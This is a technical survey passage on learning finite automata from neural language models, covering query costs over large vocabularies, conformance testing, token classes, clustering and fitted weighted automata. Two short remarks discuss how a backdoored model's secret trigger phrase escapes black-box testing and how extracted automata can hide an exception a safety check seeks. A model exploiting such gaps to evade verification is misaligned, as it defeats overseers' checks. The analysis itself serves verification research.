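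A transformer can compute the distribution after every prefix of a string in one pass, so a long string can test several transitions at once. But a string of 40 tokens passes through at most 40 transitions, so covering all the transitions of a 100-state automaton over GPT-2's vocabulary still takes at least 5 million tokens of input. A full distribution can therefore remove the factor for identifying states, but not the factor |Σ|.

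Labels showing which next symbols can still lead to acceptance sometimes don't help at all. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe languages that each contain all binary strings with a certain secret ending. Any prefix can still lead to acceptance by appending that ending, so the labels are the same for every prefix. If the ending has 30 bits, the DFA has only 31 states, but there are about a billion possible endings, and a query can rule out at most one of them per symbol.

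Learning from example strings is hard for a similar reason. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) takes any language of binary strings of length N and adds one more symbol to each string, so that the labels are the same after every prefix shorter than N. After N symbols, only the label for 0 is informative, and it shows whether the original string was in the language. An efficient algorithm for learning from such labels would therefore also learn from plain yes/no labels, which would break standard cryptography. This result corrected a 2023 workshop paper by the same researchers, which had argued that efficient learning was possible.

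A large vocabulary also makes it harder to decide when two noisy distributions match. Suppose the learner sorts probabilities into ten equal boxes between 0 and 1. At most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more, so at least 50,247 of GPT-2's tokens always fall in the lowest box. Such wide boxes keep the number of states down, but the learner ignores nearly the whole vocabulary when comparing states. The average token has a probability of only 0.00002, and boxes small enough to register differences at that scale would also separate prefixes that differ only by noise, which can produce a new state for almost every prefix.

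If a model returns text without probabilities, the learner has to estimate the distributions from samples, and detecting small differences between them takes many samples. For example, a token with a probability of 0.00002 appears on average once in 50,000 samples. *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata* proves that the running time of any algorithm structured like the existing ones must depend on how different the states' distributions are.

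### The cost of exhaustive checking

Once the learner has built an automaton, it has to check whether the model behaves the same way. Conformance testing does this with a finite list of strings, called a test suite. No finite suite can rule out every machine that behaves differently from the automaton, so guaranteeing a match requires an assumption, usually that the model has at most e more states than the automaton.

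The W-method, which dates from the 1970s, constructs a suite with this guarantee in three steps:

1. For each state of the automaton, take a prefix that leads to it.
2. Append every possible string of e + 1 symbols.
3. Append suffixes that tell the automaton's states apart, and compare the model's answers with the automaton's.

The second step needs e + 1 symbols because it can take up to e symbols to get from a known state to the most remote hidden state, and one more to test a transition from there. This gives n|Σ|^(e+1) strings, which the third step multiplies further. With full distributions, the third step may be unnecessary if no two states make the same predictions, but the exponent is still e + 1.

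For 100 states, and without the third step, the numbers are:

| Extra states allowed | 2 symbols | GPT-2, 50,257 tokens | Time for GPT-2 at 10,000 strings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5.0 million | 8 minutes |
| 1 | 400 | 250 billion | 290 days |
| 2 | 800 | 13 million billion | 40,000 years |

With two symbols, about 200,000 strings are enough to allow for ten extra states. With GPT-2's vocabulary, allowing for even one extra state is a large project, and two are infeasible. A computer 50,000 times as fast would allow for only one more.

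Testing is a bottleneck even for ordinary software, which has far fewer inputs than a language model. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes testing as a bottleneck, and the survey *Model Learning* (2019) names large alphabets as a particular difficulty for conformance testing. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, who worked with 46 models of network protocols and bank cards, consider test suites for more than three extra states typically infeasible. The largest of those models has 66 states and 13 inputs.

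They also tried assuming that a short string of inputs is enough to tell any two states apart. In 23 of the 46 models, a single input is enough, and in more than two thirds, at most two are. If h inputs are assumed to always suffice, the learner can try every string of h + 1 inputs from each state and needs no equivalence queries, however many states there are. This takes up to n|Σ|^(h+1) queries. For 66 states, 13 inputs and h = 2, that is about 145,000. With GPT-2's vocabulary in place of the 13 inputs, it would be more than 8 quadrillion. This assumption replaces the one about extra states, but the number of queries still grows exponentially, in this case with h.

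No black-box method can avoid this growth while keeping the guarantee. Suppose the automaton has one state and rejects everything, while the model accepts exactly the strings that end in a secret sequence of e tokens. A DFA for the model needs only e more states. There are |Σ|^e possible sequences, and a yes/no query tests only one of them, the last e tokens of the string. Even if the model answers after every prefix, a string of 40 tokens tests at most 40 sequences. A language model trained to misbehave after a secret trigger phrase poses the same problem. If the trigger is three arbitrary tokens, there are 127 trillion possibilities.

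### What sampling leaves unchecked

The usual way to avoid this cost is the random-sampling test introduced earlier, which goes back to Angluin. The test samples (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) strings for the i-th equivalence query, and this formula does not include the vocabulary size.

Suppose the automaton is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. Each random string then misses the error with probability less than 1 − ε, and r independent strings all miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)^r, which is at most e^(−εr), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With the number of strings in the formula, this last bound is δ/2^i. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … over all equivalence queries is at most δ. The number of strings doesn't depend on the alphabet, because the argument uses only how often errors occur.

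Sampling therefore takes relatively few strings. An automaton with 100 states needs at most 100 equivalence queries. With ε and δ both at 0.01, these queries take about 400,000 strings in total, whether the vocabulary has 2 symbols or 50,257. But the guarantee covers only the sampled distribution, and with a large vocabulary, any choice of distribution leaves most of the automaton unchecked.

One option is to draw every token with equal probability, but nearly all the resulting strings are gibberish. If 100 of GPT-2's tokens are plausible at each step, the probability that ten random tokens are all plausible is about 1 in 10^27. When the target is the truncated support, an automaton that rejects every string would pass this test, even though it rejects all the text the model produces.

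Sampling from the model itself gives sensible text with few rare tokens. The first equivalence query takes about 530 strings. If each has 40 tokens, they pass through at most 21,200 transitions, or 0.4% of the 5 million in a 100-state automaton. A transition that occurs in one string out of a million has a 0.05% chance of appearing in any of the 530. If 99% of the model's strings use only 100,000 of the transitions, the other 98% of transitions could all be wrong and the automaton would still satisfy the guarantee for ε = 0.01.

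Comparing the automaton and the model at every prefix, as Bhattamishra and colleagues do, makes each sample more informative. A string of 40 tokens then provides about 2 million labels, because each of its 41 prefixes has one label for every token in the vocabulary and one for stopping. These labels include rare tokens, but they show only whether the model allows a token, not what it would do after reading it. Checking that requires a string that contains the token.

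A smaller ε would catch rarer errors, but the number of queries would again grow exponentially. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a string of equally likely random tokens ends in a particular two-token sequence with a probability of 1 in 2.5 billion. Detecting an error that occurs only after this sequence requires an ε below that probability, and the first equivalence query alone then takes about 13 billion strings. Another distribution can make some endings more likely only by making others less likely, so at least one of the 2.5 billion possible two-token endings always has a probability of 1 in 2.5 billion or less.

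## When can tokens be merged into classes without changing the automaton?

Two tokens can share a class throughout an automaton only if swapping one for the other never changes the model's answer, whatever text comes before and after. To share a class at a single state, they only need to lead to the same next state. If the vocabulary Σ falls into k classes, an automaton with n states has nk transitions instead of n|Σ|. With 100 states and 10 classes, it has 1,000 transitions, compared with about 5 million if each GPT-2 token is kept separate. Researchers call this merging alphabet abstraction.

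### The exact condition

Let f(w) be the model's answer for the string w, either a yes or no or a next-token distribution. Two tokens a and b are interchangeable everywhere if f(pas) = f(pbs) for every prefix p and every suffix s. In the smallest DFA, a and b then lead to the same next state from every state. If they led to different states from some state, some suffix would distinguish those two states, and swapping a for b before that suffix would change the answer. Swapping the tokens at several positions also leaves the answer unchanged, because one can make the swaps one at a time.

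Howar, Steffen and Merten (2011), in *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement*, prove that for any starting classes, there is exactly one coarsest way to split them further so that the condition holds. In the worst case, every token gets its own class.

Tokens a and b can share a class at a single state, the one reached by a fixed prefix p, if f(pas) = f(pbs) for every suffix s. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2013) applies this condition to machines that also produce an output at each step, so it requires both tokens to produce the same output as well as lead to the same next state.

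Merging tokens separately at each state can leave far fewer classes than merging them across the whole automaton. A DFA with n states has at most n classes at each state, one for each possible next state. Tokens share a class across the whole automaton only if they lead to the same next state from each of the n states, and there are nⁿ ways to assign a next state to every state. For n = 7, that is 823,543 ways, so a seven-state DFA could put every GPT-2 token in its own class.

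### Merging "not" with "very"

Consider a classifier that accepts positive phrases over seven tokens: "very", "really", "not", "good", "great", "bad" and "awful". The first judgement word decides the result, and each "not" before it reverses the result. The smallest DFA has four states:

| State | very, really | not | good, great | bad, awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (start) | Plain | Negated | Positive | Negative |
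| Negated | Negated | Plain | Negative | Positive |
| Positive (accepting) | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

The four columns are the token classes that are valid at every state, and they reduce 28 transitions to 16. At each of the states Positive and Negative, all seven tokens lead to the same next state, so choosing classes separately for each state reduces the number to 10.

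Suppose we put "not" in the same class as "very" and "really" because all three are modifiers. The classifier accepts "very good" and rejects "not good", but both phrases now become "modifier, good". From the start state, a modifier can lead to Plain or to Negated, so the machine is no longer deterministic. L* can't handle this because it requires exactly one answer for each string.

The method of Howar and colleagues repairs such mistakes during learning. The learner picks one representative from each class, here "very", "good" and "bad", and builds its table only from strings of representatives. At first it sees no contradiction and proposes a DFA with three states that ignores all modifiers. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample "really not great", which the classifier rejects. The learner replaces its tokens with their representatives from left to right:

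1. "very not great" is still negative.
2. "very very great" is positive, so replacing "not" changed the answer.

The prefix "very" and the suffix "great" now show that "not" and "very" differ. The learner tests each member of the old class between them. "Really" gives the same result as "very" and stays in its class, while "not" gets its own class. One more counterexample, "not bad", reveals the Negated state and completes the DFA.

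Howar and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network protocol with infinitely many possible messages. One split, between messages with even and odd sequence numbers, was enough to obtain an exact four-state machine.

### Learning predicates on an ordered alphabet

A symbolic automaton has predicates on its edges instead of single symbols. A predicate is a condition such as "is 'good' or 'great'" or "is a number below 50". In a deterministic symbolic automaton, every symbol satisfies the predicate on exactly one edge leaving each state. The usual requirements are that predicates can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and that an algorithm can decide whether at least one symbol satisfies a given predicate (*Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, 2026). The alphabet may then be infinite.

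Mens and Maler extend L* to alphabets with an order, such as numbers, and assume that each class is an interval. The smallest member of an interval represents it. Their example is a language of strings of numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 100:

1. The learner puts all numbers in one class, represented by 0. The empty string is not in the language but 0 is, so 0 leads to a new state. There, too, all numbers start out in one class. The learner proposes an automaton with two states.
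2. The teacher returns the counterexample 50, which is not in the language. Since the teacher always returns the smallest counterexample, the automaton must be right about all numbers below 50. The learner cuts the start state's class at 50.
3. The counterexample "0, 30" cuts the class at the second state at 30.
4. The counterexample "50, 0" has a different cause, since 50 and 0 are already representatives. The learner had assumed that 50 leads back to the start state, but a 0 leads to acceptance from there and not after 50. So 50 leads to a new state. The learner adds 0 as a test suffix, which reveals a fourth state as well.
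5. Three more counterexamples cut the class at the state reached by 50, at 20, 80 and 50.

The final automaton has four states and nine edges. When Mens and Maler restricted the alphabet to the whole numbers from 1 to 100, their learner needed 17 queries, while L* needed about 1,000.

The number of counterexamples and membership queries does not depend on the size of the alphabet, because the learner tests only one representative per class and each border determines the class of the numbers on either side. If no state has more than m classes, the learner needs at most n − 1 counterexamples to find the n states and n(m − 1) to find the borders. It makes on the order of mn² membership queries. For 100 states and 10 classes per state, that is about 100,000 queries, compared with 500 million if every GPT-2 token were its own class.

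However, the teacher has to find a shortest counterexample and, among the shortest, the one that comes first in dictionary order. Mens and Maler call this a strong assumption and suggest using random samples instead and accepting slightly misplaced borders.

### Merging without an order

Howar, Isberner and their colleagues assume no order on the symbols and no other knowledge about them. Their learners define a class only by how its members behave on the witnesses found so far. Once a class has been split, placing another symbol takes at least one query to the system. The finished automaton can read a new text by itself only if the learner has already sorted the whole vocabulary into classes.

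Isberner and colleagues compared a version of L* with both kinds of merging:

| System | States | Symbols | Most classes at one state | Queries, L* | Queries, same classes everywhere | Queries, classes per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial machine | 75 | 1,024 | 2 | 80,473,959 | 2,795,183 | 80,455 |
| Country calling codes | 204 | 200 | 55 | 320,200 | 10,953 | 2,600 |
| Biometric passport | 5 | 264 | 6 | 348,744 | 2,052 | 2,966 |
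| Peterson3 (benchmark model) | 1,328 | 57 | 4 | 8,775,306 | out of memory | 590,786 |

In the artificial machine, no two of the 1,024 symbols are interchangeable everywhere, but every state has at most two classes. Using separate classes for each state reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1,000. Most of this reduction comes from L* having been set up with one table column for every symbol from the start, which gives 75 × 1,024 × 1,024, or 79 million, cells. The remaining 80,455 queries are slightly more than the number of transitions, 75 × 1,024 = 76,800, which is about what one would expect if the learner has to test every symbol once at every state. Merging made the automaton much smaller, but the number of queries was still proportional to |Σ|.

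Learning the automaton for the calling codes took far fewer queries than it has transitions. When all symbols seem to behave alike at a state, the learner leaves them in one class and relies on the teacher for a counterexample if that is wrong. This takes more equivalence queries. Their number rose from 1 to 204 for the calling codes and from 43 to 3,986 for Peterson3. For a language model, sampling has to replace these queries, and it can easily miss a rare token in the wrong class.

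### Which predicates can a learner handle?

To avoid testing every symbol, the learner needs a family of predicates that suits the alphabet. MAT\*, an algorithm from 2018, lets users supply a separate learner for any family they choose. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes MAT\* as a combination of the TTT algorithm with active learning of predicates. MAT\* runs one predicate learner per edge. To answer a predicate learner's query about whether a symbol belongs on its edge, MAT\* queries the system to see where the symbol leads.

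The experiments with MAT\* used an alphabet of 65,536 characters, more than GPT-2 has tokens. The targets were 15 regular expressions, many of them from filters that protect websites against malicious input. Each predicate was a list of characters or "everything except" such a list. TTT ran out of memory on all 15 targets, while MAT\* learned them all. One target with 179 states took 66,477 membership queries and 1,486 equivalence queries, although its full transition table would have 11.7 million entries. Another, with 175 states, took 3.2 million membership queries because its character classes were larger and harder to learn. A list of k characters can require up to 2k counterexamples, so such predicates work well only if all but a few characters behave alike.

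An algorithm that can efficiently learn symbolic automata can also efficiently learn their predicates. This is because, for any predicate, learning the automaton that accepts exactly the one-symbol strings satisfying it amounts to learning the predicate itself. Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2023) use a necessary condition of this kind to derive the first negative result on learning symbolic automata with queries. Their paper, *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, also gives a similar condition for learning from given examples.

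If any set of tokens may be a predicate, GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2^50,257 of them, and it takes 50,257 yes/no answers to identify one. The factor |Σ| is then back. So someone has to choose a smaller family before the extraction starts, and none of the obvious choices fits tokens well:

- **Intervals** need a meaningful order. A token's number in the vocabulary mostly reflects when the tokenizer's training procedure created it. If 1,000 interchangeable tokens were scattered at random over GPT-2's numbering, they would form about 980 separate runs. Separating them from the rest would take nearly 2,000 intervals.
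- **Spelling** works for classes such as "consists of digits". A predicate can itself be an automaton that reads the characters of a token, and MAT\* has learned such nested automata for 18 artificial languages. But "not", "never" and "hardly" have no spelling pattern in common.
- **Meaning** would put these three words together, for instance by clustering the model's internal vectors. But similar meaning does not guarantee that tokens are interchangeable, as "not" and "very" would show if a clustering method grouped them as modifiers.

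Mens and Maler also cover symbols with several numerical coordinates. Their method requires that if two points belong to a class, so does every point that lies between them in all coordinates. Language models also represent tokens as vectors, but there is no apparent reason why the tokens a model treats alike should meet this condition.

### Splitting the alphabet among components

A different approach keeps the symbols separate but divides them among several small automata that run in parallel. Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* that current learners do not scale beyond a few hundred symbols. In their system, COALA, each automaton ignores symbols outside its own alphabet. A symbol shared by several automata can occur only when all of them allow it.

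COALA starts with one component per symbol and enlarges the components' alphabets when the observations require it. Suppose the system allows "a, b" but not "b" alone. Separate components for a and b could not express this, because the component for b would receive the same string, "b", in both cases. So a and b must share an alphabet.

Learning components separately can take much less work because the number of joint states is the product of the components' state counts. Ten independent components with 10 states each have 10 billion joint states, but separate learners only have to find 100 in total. In tests on more than 630 systems, Henry and colleagues needed up to 100,000 times fewer membership queries than with a single learner.

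COALA's approach only works if many symbols don't affect each other. If two symbols never occur in the same component, swapping them when they are adjacent must not change the answer. In text, word order usually matters. For example, "not good but cheap" and "good but not cheap" contain the same words but mean different things. For ordinary language, COALA would probably have to put most tokens into one large component, which would remove its advantage.

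### Do tokens meet the conditions?

Which tokens can be merged depends on what behaviour of the model the automaton should copy. For a yes/no classifier on a narrow topic, such as whether a film review is positive, large classes are plausible because most words don't affect the answer.

If the target is the full next-token distribution, hardly any two tokens are interchangeable. A model that can copy text gives "very" a high probability after "Repeat this word: very" and "really" a high probability after "Repeat this word: really". These distributions would differ even if the probabilities were sorted into very coarse bins. The same prompt separates almost any pair of tokens. It also prevents merging tokens at just the state reached after "Repeat this word:", because each token has to lead from there to its own state. If GPT-2 could copy every token in its vocabulary, an exact PDFA would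 need at least 50,257 states for this one prompt.

A tolerance does not restore the guarantee, because small differences can add up. If swapping two tokens never changes any next-token probability by more than 0.01, a text with 100 such swaps could still change a probability by as much as 1.

Each state of a PDFA stores the probabilities of individual tokens, even if its edges carry sets of tokens. The only obstacle to merging tokens is therefore that they may lead to different states.

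The truncated support is much more favourable. With a cut-off of 0.05, at most 20 tokens remain at any step, because the probabilities add up to 1. All other tokens lead to the dead state, so they form a single class, and one call to the model identifies them. For 100 states, the learner has to follow at most 2,000 transitions instead of 5 million. Exhaustive checking also needs fewer strings, because it only has to extend them with the remaining tokens. Allowing for two extra states takes at most 100 × 20³ = 800,000 strings, compared with 13 million billion for the whole vocabulary, again not counting the suffixes that tell states apart.

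This saving applies only to text that the model would generate under that cut-off, and it doesn't limit the number of states. In a story, "Anna" and "Maria" may both pass the cut-off as a character's name, but they lead to different states if the model later repeats the name. With three characters and 20 possible names for each, the automaton needs 8,000 states just to record the names.

### Small automata over full vocabularies

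Automata over a complete vocabulary can still be small, as constrained decoding shows. This technique uses an automaton to limit the tokens a model may produce at each step so that the output follows a required format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) applies it to Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two models that fill in many positions of a text at once. Each edge of the paper's automata is labeled with the set of all tokens that lead from one state to another.

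The table gives the sizes for Dream-7B. In the function-calling tasks, the model must write a call to a piece of software in a prescribed format.

| Task | Median states | Most states | Median edges | Most edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, xLAM data, JSON | 154 | 1,400 | 542 | 7,414 |
| Function calls, BFCL live data, JSON | 385 | 2,459 | 1,317 | 9,901 |
| Function calls, BFCL non-live data, Python | 90 | 713 | 319 | 3,738 |
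| 4×4 Sudoku | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Maths problems with marked formulas | 56 | 56 | 745 | 745 |
| Database queries in SQL (nondeterministic) | 8,796 | 19,509 | 85,415 | 171,580 |

Automata for function calls have only about three or four edges per state. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a separate transition for each token, 385 states would have 19 million transitions instead of about 1,300 edges. The tokenizer makes little difference. With LLaDA-8B's tokenizer, the numbers of states are the same, and the median numbers of edges in the function-calling tasks are about 5% to 6% lower.

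These automata are small because they leave out most of what determines the output. The automaton for maths problems allows any text outside the marked formulas, so it doesn't have to distinguish between explanations. The Sudoku automaton enforces the layout and the given digits, but not the rules for rows, columns and boxes, which would require an exponentially larger DFA. The SQL automata are nondeterministic because equivalent DFAs would also be exponentially large. L* and its relatives produce DFAs, so they would have to build those larger versions.

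These automata come from formats and grammars that people wrote, not from a model. They describe what the output should look like, which can differ greatly from what the model produces. Without constraints, Dream-7B followed the required format on the BFCL live data in JSON in 86.7% of its outputs when it always chose the most likely tokens, but in only 31.2% when it sampled from its distribution. Dang and Ermon also found errors that the format permits. Asked to set an air conditioner to cool, the model chose the fan speed "HIGH" where the reference answer had "MID", and the automaton accepts both.

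An extracted automaton would have to represent the model's own choices and its violations of the format. These can take far more states than the format itself, as they did for the network that Weiss and colleagues trained on simple JSON lists.

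## Can clustering hidden states or sampling text cope with a full vocabulary?

Both methods can handle tens of thousands of tokens, because they don't try every token in every state. They run the network on text, record what it does, and build an automaton from the records, so the computation they need depends mainly on the amount of text. However, they lack the guarantees of L*. Most combinations of state and token never come up in the text, and the automaton's behaviour on them is a guess.

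### Clustering states and counting transitions

State clustering has four steps:

1. Run the network on many texts and save a vector of its internal values or outputs after each word.
2. Group similar vectors and treat each group as a state.
3. For each word, count how often reading it took the network from one group to another.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities by dividing each one by the total of its row.

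The result is a weighted automaton with one matrix per word. Row i of a word's matrix gives the probabilities of moving from state i to each state when the automaton reads that word.

The automaton needs probabilities because the groups only approximate the classes that an exact DFA would use. For example, the classifier for positive phrases might be equally uncertain after "very" and after "not", so a clustering method could put both prefixes in the same group. Reading "good" would then sometimes lead to a positive group and sometimes to a negative one. L* would split the state when it found this conflict, whereas clustering keeps the state and records that "good" leads to the positive group in, say, 80% of cases.

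Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, applied this approach to two text classifiers that were both LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The first sorts news headlines into seven topics. After training on 20,000 headlines, it classified 81% of another 8,000 correctly. The second detects toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages with 90% accuracy. They selected 50,000 comments for it, half of them toxic, and used four fifths for training.

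Wei and colleagues grouped the networks' output probabilities instead of their hidden vectors, so each state represents a typical prediction based on the text so far, such as "probably sport, possibly US news". They used 40 groups for the headlines and 20 for the comments.

### Why most combinations never occur

The headlines contain 20,317 different words, so with 40 states the matrices have 40 × 20,317 = 812,680 rows. The dataset has only 205,927 words in total, and each can fill at most one row, so at least 74% of the rows stay empty.

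The true share of empty rows is higher because a few common words make up much of the text. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. From this, Wei and colleagues estimate that the median word occurs 2N/(m ln m) times in a text of N words with m different ones. For the headlines, that is about two occurrences, which can fill at most 2 of the word's 40 rows. Applying the same estimate to every word shows that at most about 97,000 rows, or 12%, can contain data.

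A language model can generate more text, but the amount needed is large. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens followed Zipf's law, the rarest would appear about once in 544,000 tokens. For an automaton with 1,000 states, the text would have to be about 544 million tokens long for the rarest token to appear once per state on average. Many states would still have no examples of it, because a rare token tends to appear in only a few kinds of context.

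Using fewer states leaves fewer gaps but also merges more prefixes that the network treats differently. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 groups and found that, with simple ways of filling the gaps, agreement with the network fell steadily as the number of groups rose.

### Filling the gaps

One simple option is to fill empty rows with zeros, but then the automaton loses the weight on a state whenever it reads a word that never occurred in that state. After a few rare words, no weight is left, and for most headlines the output was zero for every topic. Another option is to give every next state the same probability, which preserves the total weight but erases what the automaton had stored in that state.

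Wei and colleagues instead assume that a word has similar effects in similar states, and that many words have no effect. To fill a row, they combine the word's counts from the other states, weighting each state by e^(−d), where d is the distance between the groups' average output probabilities. The combined row receives a share β of the probability (0.3 in the experiments), and the remaining 1 − β goes to staying in the same state.

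In their worked example with three states, the word occurred four times in state 1, leading once back to state 1 and three times to state 2. It occurred twice in state 2, leading once to each of these states, and never in state 3. State 1 is more similar to state 3 than state 2 is, so its counts get twice the weight. The weighted counts are 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 for moving to state 1 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for moving to state 2, which gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Setting β = 0.5 halves these probabilities and adds 0.5 for staying in state 3, so the row for state 3 is 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

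A second repair, meant to preserve context, keeps a share α of the automaton's previous distribution over states at every word and updates only the rest. Each matrix E becomes αI + (1 − α)E, where I is the identity matrix. With α = 0.2, the row from the example becomes 0.12, 0.28 and 0.6. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.4 for headlines and 0.2 for comments. The retained context fades quickly. An update's direct share of the distribution j words later is (1 − α)α^j, which is 0.6% for α = 0.4 and j = 5.

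For the third repair, Wei and colleagues add variants of the training sentences, replacing some words with similar ones and others with a marker for unknown words. In "I really like this movie", for example, the marker replaces "really" and "appreciate" replaces "like". Rare words then occur more often, and the marker's matrix can stand in for words that the dataset lacks.

The extended version, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports two measures of fidelity on the test texts. Agreement is the share of texts that the automaton and the network label the same way. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ, and is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

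| Version of the automaton | Headlines, agreement | Headlines, divergence | Comments, agreement | Comments, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rows filled with zeros | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Empty rows filled with equal probabilities | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Empty rows filled from similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| The same, with retained context | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
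| The same, with added text | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

The final version of the method is fast, taking 85 seconds for the headlines and 315 seconds for the comments, not counting the time spent training the networks. Most of the improvement comes from how the method fills the empty rows. Retaining context improves the labels slightly but makes the probabilities less accurate, because the automaton then reacts too weakly to each new word.

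Even the best version of the automaton disagrees with the network on 16% of the headlines, about 1,300 of the 8,000. The network is wrong on 19%. When the automaton mislabels a headline, finding out whether the network makes the same mistake therefore requires running the network.

The test texts also come from the same sources as the training texts, so these figures are weak evidence about unusual input. Filling rows from similar states could even hide the behaviour that a safety check is meant to find. Suppose a network labels a comment harmless whenever a certain rare word follows an insult. If the text lacks this combination, the automaton uses the word's ordinary effect instead, and its matrices don't show the exception.

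### What the matrices reveal

The main automaton has 20,317 matrices of 40 × 40 entries, or 32.5 million numbers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such transition rules are hard to interpret when the alphabet is large.

They therefore reduce each matrix to one score per topic. The score is the average change in the topic's probability when the automaton reads the word, giving more weight to common states. The highest-scoring words for sport include "players", "lockout" and "rangers", and those for business include "stocks" and "dollar". "Apple" scores highly for both business and technology.

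Wei and colleagues also used the matrices to find weaknesses in the network. They looked for pairs of words that are close in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, but have very different matrices, such as "exercise" and "sports". The network assigned the headline "exercise helps her age swimmingly" to health with a probability of 98.9%, but after they replaced "exercise" with "sports", it assigned the headline to sport with a probability of 92.7%. Replacing the most influential word in this way misled the network on 34% of headlines, compared with 17% when they chose the replacement by GloVe similarity alone.

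These results are convincing because Wei and colleagues checked them on the network itself. But they concern the effects of single words, averaged over all states. They don't show how the network combines words across a text, which an automaton's states are supposed to explain.

Clustering also lacks a step like the equivalence query to find and correct errors. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2025) propose adding one in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*. Their algorithm would build a weighted automaton from queries and search for counterexamples by comparing it with a clustered version of the network, much as Weiss and colleagues did for DFAs. They have not yet tested the idea. A large vocabulary would also become a problem again, because the learner has to fill a separate block of the Hankel matrix for every symbol.

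### Fitting probabilities to fixed states

Another approach is to choose the automaton's states in advance and use the model only to set the probabilities. *Approximating Probabilistic Models as Weighted Finite Automata* (Suresh, Roark and colleagues, 2021) sets these probabilities to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over texts the model generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the text to the automaton's.

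In the main experiments of Suresh and colleagues, a state usually stands for the last two words. A vocabulary of 32,000 words gives about a billion pairs and 33 trillion transitions. To avoid storing them all, they use failure transitions. Each state lists only some of the possible next words. If the next word isn't on the list, the automaton moves to the state for a shorter context, such as the last word alone, and checks the list there. This reduces the automaton to 2 million n-grams, the word sequences for which it stores a probability.

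The method first estimates how often the model would produce each word while the automaton is in each state. For a neural model, this requires sampling sentences. The algorithm follows each sentence through the automaton and, at every position, adds the model's whole next-word distribution to the counts of the current state. Suppose two sampled sentences reach the state for "saw the". In the first, the model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and in the second, it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The counts are then 0.8 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog". Each position updates the counts for all 32,000 words, while ordinary counting would update only the count for the word the model generated.

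Without failure transitions, the best probabilities are the counts divided by their total, here 0.4 and 0.6. With failure transitions, the second step is harder, because the probabilities for a short context also affect every longer context that falls back on it. The quantity to maximise at each state is then a difference of two concave functions (functions that curve downwards). The algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation at the current estimate, solves the easier problem, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The solution it finds may not be the best overall.

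Suresh and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM language model trained on 132 million words of English broadcast news and measured perplexity on another 20 million words. A perplexity of 60 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Automaton fitted to the LSTM, n-grams chosen from the training text | 140.8 |
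| Automaton fitted to the LSTM, n-grams chosen from the LSTM's samples | 143.9 |
| Ordinary n-gram model, counted from the training text | 144.4 |
| Ordinary n-gram model, counted from the LSTM's samples | 151.8 |

Using the full distributions helps, since both fitted automata beat the model that only counts the sampled words. But even with 32 million sampled sentences, the best automaton is barely better than an n-gram model built without a neural network. It gives the test text a probability about 2.3 times lower per word than the LSTM does, which compounds to a factor of about 20 million over 20 words.

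The main problem is the choice of states. Suresh and colleagues calculated that no choice of probabilities could bring this automaton's perplexity on the test text below 121.1, assuming their algorithm finds the optimum. When they took the n-grams from the test text itself, 11 million of them, the automaton fitted to the LSTM reached a perplexity of 81. That figure is optimistic because they built this automaton using word combinations they knew would appear in the test.

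These automata are useful where speed and memory matter, such as in phone keyboards. They are easy to read one state at a time, since each state lists the words likely to follow a short phrase. But because the researchers chose the states, the automaton doesn't show which distinctions the LSTM makes between longer contexts.

### Hidden Markov models over the whole vocabulary

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, generates text by moving at random among h hidden states and producing one token at each step. One table gives the probability of each move between states, and another gives each state's probability of producing each token. An HMM is a weighted automaton in which entry (i, j) of a token's matrix is the probability of moving from state i to state j times the probability that state j produces the token.

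This structure makes a large vocabulary manageable. A general weighted automaton with h states needs h² numbers per token, while an HMM needs only h per token plus one shared table of h² transition probabilities. For 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary, that means 223 million numbers instead of 843 billion. However, the HMM's next state depends on the current state and not on the token just produced, so a token in the prefix can influence predictions only by changing how likely each hidden state is.

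Researchers mainly use HMMs to control what a language model writes. Suppose a sentence has to end with "in the park". Before choosing each token, a controller would ideally know how likely the model is to reach this ending afterwards, but calculating that would mean summing over an enormous number of continuations. An HMM can do the calculation exactly for its own distribution. The controller therefore multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate of the probability that the text will then meet the requirement.

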